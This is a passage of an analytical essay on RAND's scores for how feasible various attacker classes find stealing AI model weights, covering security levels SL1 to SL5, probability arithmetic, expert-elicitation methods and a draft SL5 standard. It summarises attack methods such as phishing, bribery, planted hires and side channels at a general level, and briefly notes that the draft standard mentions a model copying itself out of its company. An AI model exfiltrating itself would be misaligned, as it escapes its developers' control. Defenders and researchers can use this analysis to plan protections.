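By this measure, a lone professional (OC2) is only slightly more dangerous than an amateur (OC1). OC2 has ten times the budget of OC1 but scores higher on just nine of the 38 methods, each time by a single point. The biggest increase comes with organised gangs (OC3), which score higher than OC2 on 28 methods. OC2 has a better than 60 per cent chance of success with only two methods, social engineering and known flaws on out-of-date machines, while OC3 has such a chance with 13. A company that worries about professional hackers but ignores organised gangs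 therefore overlooks the largest increase in attackers' chances of success.

OC5 scores 5 on 20 of the 38 methods and falls short of near-certainty on the other 18. It would rarely need some of these. Others depend on luck or on decisions people made long ago. For example, a deliberate backdoor helps only if the attacker has got one into a product that the target company uses. RAND describes the US National Security Agency's record with backdoors as mixed, even though few organisations have more influence over technical standards.

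### Eight, nine or about a dozen

RAND uses the scores to identify attacks that are a concern only when the attacker is a state. It counts eight methods that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table shows nine, the eight in the OC4 group above plus military takeover. The most likely explanation is that RAND counted the methods that become feasible at OC4 and missed military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. The report's summary gives the number as "about a dozen", which doesn't match any obvious way of counting.

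The mistake is small, but the count matters because RAND suggests that many companies may not be considering these methods. A company that plans to resist only gangs and insiders could leave out all nine, but it would be accepting up to a 20 per cent chance that each one succeeds.

The scores of 1 for OC3 in this group deserve some suspicion too. RAND's only example of an armed break-in is a raid on a data centre in Chicago, where the attackers incapacitated a guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Nothing in that account suggests a state was behind it, and the raid shows that criminals are willing and able to enter such buildings by force. Perhaps OC3 still scores 1 because thieves who want to resell servers are not after the data on them, and a server full of encrypted files may not bring anyone closer to the weights.

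### Tricking, bribing and planting people

Social engineering scores 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the highest row in the table. An amateur does well partly because good tools are cheap. RAND cites a phishing service, reportedly sold for $400 a month, that can get past the common kinds of two-step login, and an OC1 attacker has up to $1,000 to spend. The score depends just as much on the victim's basic security. Such services are designed to get around codes from texts and apps, but the hardware keys of the second security level resist phishing. The same amateur would presumably score lower against a company that used them.

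Even against the average company, the score of 3 may be too high. RAND cites a survey by Barracuda, a security firm, in which one in five organisations had accounts compromised through targeted phishing during 2021. That figure covers a whole year and every kind of attacker, whereas a 3 means that a single amateur operation lasting several days has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success. The comparison is inexact because the survey could count only the compromises that organisations knew about and the score describes the most capable amateurs, both of which could justify a higher score. But many compromised accounts wouldn't help an attacker reach a model's weights, so they wouldn't count as successes.

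The row reaches the maximum score at OC3, so it can't rise for more capable attackers. A top intelligence service is surely better at deception than a criminal gang, but both get the same score.

Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for OC1 through OC5. Extortion is the only other method in the table with a three-point jump between neighboring classes. OC3's larger budget explains only part of bribery's jump from OC2, since even a lone professional could try one approach RAND describes, paying an employee to try out a new product without revealing that the payment is a bribe.

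OC3's score of 4 may be better explained by who the method and the class include. The method's full name is "bribes and cooperation", and it covers working with employees who already want revenge or believe in a cause. OC3 includes disgruntled employees by definition. If the experts had these people in mind, the 4 partly reflects a willing insider who is already in place, and it overstates how easily a gang could bribe an employee. It is also odd that OC4 scores no higher than OC3, since OC4's teams include professional recruiters of sources. The band may hide a difference, because chances of 62 and 78 per cent both score 4.

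Getting the attacker's own candidate hired scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. The four-point gap between OC3 and OC5 is the widest between those two classes in the table, matched only by evading physical access controls and gaining leverage over the company. Time is a likely reason for the gap in candidate placement. An OC3 operation lasts several months, which leaves little time to train someone, get them through a hiring process and wait for them to gain access. OC4 has a year and OC5 has several years. According to RAND, many organisations look for similar qualities in applicants, so a state can also prepare agents long before it knows which company they will join.

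Together, the two rows suggest that a company facing gangs should worry more about its current employees than about new hires. Against the strongest states, it has to worry equally about both, because OC5 scores 5 in both rows.

### Leaking signals and simple mistakes

Side channels score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to steal a whole set of weights this way, because the weights are huge and the leaks are slow. At a thousand bits per second, one terabyte would take about 250 years to leak. A 128-bit encryption key would take about an eighth of a second, and the right key can decrypt the weights. The scores make sense only under RAND's definition of success, which counts progress such as stealing a key.

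The low scores for weaker attackers reflect more than cost. RAND mentions an experiment in which researchers recovered decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000, well within OC2's budget. A lone professional would still need unusual expertise, a place close enough to the right machine, and a machine that leaks usable information. If any one of these is unlikely, the score is 1. The OC5 score of 3 is less certain than it looks, because side channels were among the methods RAND's experts disagreed about most.

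Misconfiguration, where someone sets up a system wrongly or fails to apply a security policy, scores 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for OC1 through OC5. An amateur with a weekend scores only one point below a state with a billion dollars, probably because attackers can look for mistakes but can't easily cause them. OC5 would almost always be able and willing to exploit a useful mistake, so the main uncertainty is whether one exists. Its score of 3 is therefore an estimate that about half of average technology companies have a configuration error that would help someone reach the weights.

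That estimate is at least plausible. RAND cites the case of Microsoft, which in 2023 accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, through a token that gave access to more data than intended. An amateur who came across the token would have needed very little skill to use it.

Extra copies of sensitive data also result from carelessness, yet OC4 and OC5 score 5 for finding and using them. By the same reasoning, the experts must have thought that nearly every company has a poorly guarded copy of something important. Defenders can act on this more easily than on most of the table, because they can search for stray copies without knowing who the attacker is.

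### What the asterisks warn of

RAND put asterisks on social engineering, password guessing and the five AI-specific methods. Social engineering has one because personal, well-researched phishing messages used to take human effort, and by 2024 language models were already automating the work. The AI-specific methods are new, and most of the experts agreed that their feasibility was very uncertain. For extraction, one open question is whether a thief could do anything useful with only part of the weights. RAND doesn't explain the asterisk on password guessing.

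An asterisk does not show which way a score might change. Better tools could make an attack easier, and better defences could make it harder. Social engineering already scores 5, the maximum, for the three strongest classes, so improvements in the attack could raise only the scores for OC1 and OC2. The scores for extraction are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so they could rise for every class.

A score without an asterisk isn't necessarily stable. In 2024, attacks through outside code, such as the free software packages that most companies build into their products, scored 1 for OC1 and had no asterisk. At a workshop Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025, experts judged software supply chain attacks feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They considered hardware supply chain attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2.

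Part of that difference may come from how the studies were done. The later study concerned know-how instead of weights, and its experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers then converted to the five-point scale. Readers can't check the scores row by row, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer them for the full scores to an appendix that contains no score table. An amateur's chance of succeeding with this attack could have risen from just under 20 per cent to just over, or by a great deal more.

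## From single scores to whole operations and security levels

A company that wants to keep its weights safe has to decide which protections to buy, and it would help to know how likely each kind of attacker is to complete a theft. The scores rate single steps, so the company can't read either answer directly from them. RAND uses a simple threshold and a good deal of expert judgement to choose protections based on the scores. It doesn't calculate the chance of a whole theft, although readers may be tempted to do so from the table.

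### A threshold at 20 per cent

For each attack vector, RAND finds the weakest attacker class that scores above 1, which means a better than 20 per cent chance of success. It then places protections against that vector in the security level with the same number. Side channels first score above 1 at OC4, so protection begins at level 4, where a company shields its weight storage against the simplest attacks on radio emissions. Level 5 adds stronger measures, such as injecting noise. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so programmes for catching insiders begin at level 3.

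The researchers then adjusted the levels over repeated rounds with their experts, partly because protections affect one another and partly because any of them can fail. Some protections therefore begin earlier or later than the rule implies. Planting a portable device scores 2 even for amateurs, which calls for protection at the first level, but routine sweeps for unauthorised devices begin only at the third. Perhaps the experts thought sweeps were too expensive for a company worried only about amateurs. Data centres have guards from the second level, although direct physical access to sensitive systems scores only 1 until OC3.

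The rule has little influence on the fifth security level. Military takeover is the only attack that first scores above 1 at OC5, so the rule alone would add only defences against soldiers. But the level also adds many other measures, including a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware and personal protection for executives. Nearly all of what it adds must come from the experts' views on how strong a defence has to be, which the rule doesn't address.

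With any threshold, a small change in an attacker's chance of success can also affect the security level more than a large one. If a gang's chance of success with some method rises from 19 to 21 per cent, the score goes from 1 to 2 and the protection may drop one security level. If the chance then rises from 21 to 99 per cent, the score goes from 2 to 5 but the security level doesn't change.

### SL1 to SL5

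Each security level (SL) has a definition, which states what the system should achieve, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum protections experts think the system needs. From SL2 upwards, each benchmark includes all the protections from the levels below.

| Level | Definition | Examples of what the benchmark adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Two-step login, basic encryption | Not specified |
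| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests | Not specified |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Software interfaces that make weights harder to copy | 2 |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
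| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | Weights stored on a completely isolated network | 8 |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels. Their definitions say the system "can likely" stop the attacker, but at SL5 it's enough that someone could plausibly claim it can. That caution is reasonable, since some of the experts thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Still, a company could meet this definition with a plausible argument that turned out to be wrong.

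"Likely" is vague too, since it could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. The definitions also don't specify whether the system has to hold out for a week or for as long as the model is worth stealing. Completing a level's benchmark doesn't guarantee that a company has reached the level's goal. RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point that security teams should adapt, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

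### Repeated attempts, alternative routes and chains

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, the middle of the band for a score of 1, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. If p is only 2 per cent, 100 attempts give an 87 per cent chance. Under the definition of OC4, each leading state runs more than 100 such operations a year, though no state would aim them all at one company.

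This is why a company shouldn't read a score of 1 as "infeasible". The score also doesn't show how much repetition would help an attacker. An attack with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt and one with a 20 per cent chance both score 1, but the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 2 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second.

The same formula applies to an attacker who can choose among several methods. Eight methods score 1 for gangs and insiders but more than 1 for OC4. If each had a 10 per cent chance of working for a gang, at least one would work 57 per cent of the time, and a company that treated all eight as impossible would underestimate its risk.

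However, 10 per cent is clearly too high for many of the 1s. Amateurs score 1 on 28 methods, and at 10 per cent each, an amateur who tried them all would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. The 28 include military takeover and breaking into protected hardware, so some of these scores must stand for chances very close to zero.

A theft that requires several steps favours the defender, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them and the chances multiply. If three steps each score 3, meaning a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, the whole theft has a 6 to 22 per cent chance. Even if all three score 5, the combined chance could be as low as 51 per cent.

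Repeated attempts remove most of the reassurance that a chain's low odds of success provide. If an attacker could run that 6 to 22 per cent chain 20 times, the chance of at least one success would be 73 to 99 per cent. An analyst can therefore get almost any answer from the same scores by choosing how many steps and attempts to assume.

### Chances that depend on one another

All of these calculations treat each attempt or step as independent of the others, which is rarely true of real attacks. Suppose that an attack always succeeds against companies with a certain flaw and never against the rest, and that one company in ten has the flaw. An attacker who tries 20 companies has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, but an attacker who tries one company 20 times has only a 10 per cent chance, because every attempt will fail if that company doesn't have the flaw.

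Most attacks probably fall in between. Companies hire new people and make new mistakes, which gives a persistent attacker new chances. Attackers also learn from their failed attempts, but security teams learn from the ones they notice.

Different methods' chances of success can also be correlated, since a company that is careless about updates is probably careless about passwords too. If the eight 10 per cent methods all worked against exactly the same companies, the chance that at least one works would be 10 per cent, not 57. If no two worked against the same company, it would be 80 per cent. Shared carelessness has the opposite effect on chains. Three steps that each have a 50 per cent chance will all succeed 12.5 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if the same companies are vulnerable to all three. The simple formulas therefore tend to overstate the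 danger from many routes and understate the danger from a long chain.

RAND describes some attack vectors as "independent paths" to the weights, meaning that closing one leaves the others open. For example, an otherwise secure company can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy. That is a good reason to defend against many kinds of attack, but it doesn't justify multiplying the scores. Multiplying can count the same step twice, because a score already accounts for any earlier attacks that a method requires.

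The scores also assume an average company with first-level security. A well-defended laboratory's extra protections should lower an attacker's chances, but by different amounts for different attacks. Hardware login keys, for example, may stop nearly all phishing but do nothing about a bribed engineer. To estimate its own risk, the laboratory would need a second table showing each attacker's chances once the protections of SL2, SL3 and so on are in place. RAND's report has no such table, so a company can use the scores to help decide which protections it needs, but not to estimate how well they will work.

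In their study of how to protect AI know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly filled this gap. Their experts judged both whether attackers could carry out each method and how far protections could counter it. The researchers compared the two judgments to get "gap scores", which showed where a security level looked too weak or too strong, and adjusted the levels accordingly. Because the experts gave only yes-or-no ratings, gap scores can reveal a badly designed level but can't measure the risk that remains in a good one.

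### Cox's critique and the case for rough scales

Analysts debated ratings like these long before model weights were a concern. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the coloured grids that many organisations use to rank dangers by likelihood and severity. He showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and that it sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating. When likelier dangers tend to be milder, using a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

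RAND's table is not a risk matrix in this sense, because it rates only likelihood. Like a risk matrix, though, it loses detail, because very different chances can get the same score. A version of Cox's point about likely but mild dangers also applies, since the scores measure how often a step works but not how much closer it brings the attacker to the weights. Tricking an employee is easy but may leave most of the work undone, whereas an attacker who breaks into the hardware that holds the weights may be nearly finished. A company that started with the highest scores could spend its money on the steps that matter least.

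The best argument for a rough scale is that nobody has the data for a finer one. A figure of 67 per cent for bribery by a gang would look like a measurement but would reflect only a few people's impressions. Wide bands also make it practical to ask busy specialists about 190 combinations of method and attacker. An error within a band does not change the result under the above-1 rule, which depends only on whether the chance is above 20 per cent.

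So the scale suits RAND's purpose. A company deciding whether to start an insider-threat programme needs to know that bribery is a serious danger from OC3 upwards, but it doesn't need to know the exact probability. Cox's objections become serious when someone uses the scores to make fine distinctions in ranking methods or to calculate the odds of a theft.

### Models that use probabilities throughout

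In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue for moving from ratings to numbers, as the nuclear and aviation industries did. They built nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware from an OC3 attacker and disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 attacker. The models cover attackers who use AI against any kind of victim, but the same method would suit the theft of weights.

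Each model divides an attack into steps, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It then combines four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

For example, if ten groups each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, one attempt a year would succeed on average. RAND's scores cover only the chance of success, and only for one step at a time.

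The experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. The researchers arrange the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible results instead of a single number.

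If an operation has three steps, each with a chance of success between 40 and 60 per cent, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent. Most simulated results would fall between about 8 and 17 per cent, because a high value for one step tends to be combined with a lower value for another. The narrower range is justified only if the errors at each step are unrelated, but an expert who overrates attackers will probably do so at every step. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by running the simulation separately for each expert and then pooling the results, so that disagreements between experts widen the final range.

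In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. But the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the risk models. For estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

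The human experts also disagreed far more about how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about how it would change the chances of success. This makes the risk of weight theft harder to calculate, because repeated attempts can raise a 2 per cent chance of success to 87 per cent.

Even so, a model of this kind can reveal disagreements that a table of scores hides. Two experts who both give bribery a 4 may have quite different attacks in mind and never find out. If they have to write down how many employees a gang would approach and how likely each is to accept a bribe, they can see exactly where they disagree.

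### Adding a probability and a deadline

Another remedy is to keep the five levels but define them more precisely. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for AI 2027, a scenario about how a race to build advanced AI might unfold. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months.

Engineers can design defenses around a thief's deadline. Dean assumes that stealing the weights means moving about 2 terabytes a month, or a steady 6 megabits per second. A company that holds unexplained outgoing traffic far below that rate can make the thief miss the deadline, even if it never finds out how the thief got in.

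However, a two-month deadline fits the top class poorly because an OC5 operation can last for years. The state might spend most of that time preparing, and Dean's definition does not specify whether preparation counts towards the two months.

In online debates about state-level security, people have also suggested a two-year test, in which a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing. This is much harder to achieve than a 95 per cent chance of preventing theft over two months. A company with a 5 per cent risk of theft in every two-month period has a 46 per cent risk over two years, if the periods are independent. To keep the two-year risk at 10 to 20 per cent, it would have to keep each two-month risk between 0.9 and 1.8 per cent. Sceptics doubt that anything could protect a file in regular use that well against such an attacker, or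 that companies would accept the isolation required.

Nobody can check such figures directly, because a company would need a long record of serious attacks to tell a 5 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk. But the definitions at least make disagreements visible, since two people who both say a company is "at SL4" might have in mind risks that differ by a factor of five.

### What SL5 means in practice

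The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the fifth level into something companies can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard. The draft takes RAND's OC5 as the attacker and describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. This is a stronger claim than RAND's, because it omits the hedges "be claimed to" and "most".

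The main intended user is a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Such models could speed up the development of their successors, which would give rival states a strong reason to steal or sabotage them. The draft therefore covers research, software and the models' inputs and outputs, as well as the weights. It also mentions the danger that a model might try to copy itself out of the company, but leaves specific defences against that for later versions.

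The draft's threat model lists insiders, supply chains, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels and malicious inputs to AI systems without ranking them by feasibility. That makes sense for this attacker, OC5, which scores above 1 on all 38 of RAND's vectors, so the above-1 rule doesn't distinguish between the vectors.

One of the draft's main protections against the problem of combining chances is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosed areas that hold the weights. The limit is intended to work even if every other measure fails. Many different attacks end with copying the files over a network, and the limit obstructs them all at that step. It wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out, which is one reason the draft also requires guarded rooms and supervision by a second person.

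The other protection is a pair of encryption devices, from different suppliers, on every link between sites. If both came from the same supplier, one hidden flaw could defeat both. RAND's benchmark for SL5 has eight independent layers for the same reason. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. But if all eight run on the same compromised chip, the attacker may need to succeed only once.

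These protections would create difficulties besides their cost. Thiergart and colleagues say that the limit on outgoing data could make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the current path, AI will probably begin to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

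### Where the developers stand

Dean estimated that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second level and Google was perhaps at the third. Dean based the estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic on the assumption that about 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily research, which would make insiders hard to stop.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 made a similar distinction. The security standard it adopted for its strongest model covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, recommended particular RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind did not claim that it could already withstand the attackers those levels correspond to.

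More recent ratings come from outside the companies. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below the third level, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below the third level.

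If the ratings are right, neither company can count on stopping even a routine state operation, let alone a top-priority one. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters for other attackers, because a company at SL3 can likely stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, and a company below it may not be able to. The reason for a "just below" rating also matters. A company could fall short because it hasn't finished one item on the benchmark, which might make little difference to a gang's chances, or because testers reached its weights, which would show that a theft was possible.

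## How the experts were asked, and how far to trust them

The scores and the security levels are both based largely on RAND's interviews with 32 experts. The 2024 report's conclusion gives the number as 31, with no explanation for the difference.

| Background | Experts |
|---|---|
| Government national security staff who specialise in information security | 6 |
| Prominent information security experts from industry | 6 |
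| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at AI companies and four more had done so in the past. These people know best how a developer stores and uses its weights, but many would also have to work under any protections RAND recommended. Only six experts came from national security agencies, whose staff are most likely to have seen what a top state operation can do. RAND thanks 18 of the experts by name, including Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director.

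### From first estimates to a "center of mass"

RAND first asked the experts to estimate feasibility on the five-point scale. The researchers turned the answers into tentative scores and asked the experts to correct them. The researchers then held workshops where the experts could argue with one another in person and comment again. The experts had the same written definitions of the victim, the attacker and success throughout.

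Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. If the typical expert commented on ten methods, each method would have had eight or nine opinions on average. RAND doesn't publish how many experts commented on each method or explain how it treated a lack of comment. An expert who skipped a method may have agreed with its scores, known nothing about it or run out of time. Experts may also have stayed close to the scores they had already seen, a tendency called anchoring.

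Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single scores, so the researchers couldn't calculate true averages and instead judged where the "center of mass" of opinion lay. Another team with the same notes might have decided some close cases differently. This matters most for cases between scores of 1 and 2, because the security levels depend on that boundary.

The researchers also disregarded opinions that directly conflicted with existing evidence, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker when several attackers in that class had carried it out. But a score of 1 covers any chance up to 20 per cent, so five known successes are compatible with a 1 if attackers made 100 attempts, and nobody knows how many they made. Known successes can discredit a low score, but hardly anything can discredit a high one, because failed attacks rarely become public. Some scores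 may be too high as a result, especially for common attacks with many cases on record. For the secret operations of states, the missing cases probably matter more, and they bias the scores downward.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts disagreed relatively little about most digital attacks, such as stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws, but widely about supply chains, physical access, human intelligence operations and methods like wiretapping. They were especially divided over side channels and access to a large stock of zero-days. RAND links the disagreement to attacks that lie outside digital security, that academics seldom study or that few kinds of attacker use. Most experts agreed that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific attacks.

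The experts also agreed much more about OC1 through OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scale may explain part of this. Amateurs (OC1) score 1 on most of the methods, and two experts who put an amateur's chances at 1 and 15 per cent would both have answered 1. But OC5 scores 5 on more than half of the methods, so the top of the scale should have hidden disagreement in the same way. The experts' answers for OC5 still varied more.

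A combined score doesn't show how the experts' answers were spread. OC5 scores 3 for side channels, which could mean that most experts thought such an operation would work about half the time. It could also mean that half of them answered 1 and half answered 5, in which case almost nobody believed the published figure. The difference matters to a company because in the second case one group of experts is badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out which. RAND doesn't publish the spread of answers for any score.

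The experts disagreed most about whole defences. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to OC5. Both views imply that SL5 isn't worth paying for, because it would be unnecessary on the first and useless on the second. SL5 makes sense only to people whose views fall between the two. RAND says it looked for reasonable compromises when the experts' feedback conflicted, so SL5 is better understood as a negotiated position than as an average of their views.

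Nobody can test either extreme directly, because no company has built an SL5 system. The claim that SL3 is enough looks weaker, though, because American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches with what was presumably better protection than SL3 requires.

The experts also disagreed about particular protections. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company reduces the number of authorized people to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The experts heatedly debated limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters called such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents called them ineffective and harmful. The SL5 Task Force sides with the supporters in its draft standard.

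### Counting yes votes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a more structured procedure in their study of AI know-how. They sent participants worksheets two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, so that they would form opinions before hearing anyone else's. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked participants to comment on a draft.

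The panel included three specialists in human intelligence attacks and three in hardware security, two areas where the 2024 experts had struggled to agree. It had only one specialist in supply chain attacks and one in radio-based attacks.

The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers then combined and converted into scores from 1 to 5. (Another chapter says the ratings were on a 1-to-5 scale from the start, which doesn't fit the description of the method.) These scores measure how many experts agreed, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

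Suppose all 20 experts think an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success, which is a 2 on RAND's scale. If they all call anything above 20 per cent feasible, all 20 say yes and the attack scores 5. With the same beliefs about the attack, all 20 would say no and it would score 1 if they called an attack feasible only when it will probably work.

The share of yes votes would match the probability if the experts' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. With a probability of 30 per cent, for example, 30 per cent of the experts would have a lower threshold and would say yes. There is no reason to expect the thresholds to be spread this way. So subtracting an attack's 2024 score from its 2026 score would not show whether it had become easier, even if the published report included the full 2026 scores.

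Yes-or-no questions are quick and show clearly where experts agree. In the discussions, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the money, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may have known of attacks that the others had never heard of, or they may have overrated exotic attacks after spending their careers on them.

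In either case, the result depends on whom the researchers invite. If every intelligence expert gave an attack a 5 and everyone else gave it a 2, the average on a panel of 32 with six intelligence experts would be 2.6, which rounds to 3. If half the panel came from intelligence, the average would be 3.5, which rounds to 4.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers in other fields have developed stricter ways to question experts. Cooke (2007) describes structured expert judgement as an attempt to apply transparent rules to the process and treat the answers as scientific data.

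In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons given, and the experts answer again. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a famous or forceful expert has less influence. Murray and colleagues used a modified version for their model of AI-assisted cybercrime, in which nine experts gave estimates, discussed the points of contention with a facilitator and gave new estimates.

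The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has a similar structure. Each expert looks into the question and answers privately. The group then compares and discusses the answers, after which each expert privately answers again. The facilitator averages these second answers. Experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and state how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. That would suit a question like RAND's, where two experts can easily have different ideas of what counts as getting closer to the weights.

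Neither method requires a check on how good the experts' judgments are. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts with seed questions, whose answers the researchers know and the experts don't. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) applied the model to security experts, using seed questions such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the past year.

Experts typically answer each seed question with three numbers. They choose them so that, in their judgement, the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest number, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall between the lowest and highest numbers about nine times in ten, and above the middle number about as often as below it.

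The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. With q seed questions, the formula is:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2q × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the share of true answers that should fall in interval i, sᵢ is the share that did, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. When the two sets of shares match, the sum is zero and the calibration score is 1. The score falls towards zero as the shares differ more.

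Experts could get good calibration scores by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

The table shows three imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions. The information scores are invented, and the cut-off for calibration is 0.05.

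| Expert | Truth below the range | In the lower part | In the upper part | Above the range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

C's ranges miss the truth six times out of ten, even though C sounds the most precise. Suppose that A, B and C put a gang's chance of succeeding with some attack at 40, 70 and 95 per cent. Their plain average is 68 per cent, which is a 4 on RAND's scale, but Cooke's weights lower it to 52 per cent, which is a 3.

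Cooke and a colleague, Goossens, compared these weights with equal weights and with relying on the best single expert. Cooke's weights did best in 27 of 45 cases and beat equal weights in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison may have favoured Cooke's method, because it scored the results by multiplying calibration by information, which is also how the method sets its weights.

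The experts' weights also depend on the quality of the seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that more questions give better estimates of an expert's calibration, and that equal weights avoid the uncertainty in those estimates. Related questions make the test less informative than it looks. If all ten come from one year's crime statistics, for example, an expert who misjudges that year may get most of them wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

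### How well security experts judge attacks

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt used Cooke's method to estimate attackers' chances in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (2012), more than a decade before RAND's report. They covered 24 scenarios in which an attacker uses a software flaw to run code on someone else's machine. The experts' weighted estimates ranged from 15 to 67 per cent for attacks on servers and from 43 to 67 per cent for attacks on clients, the machines and programs that connect to servers. On RAND's scale, the server attacks would score anything from 1 to 4 depending on the scenario, a variation that a single score for an "average" company doesn't show.

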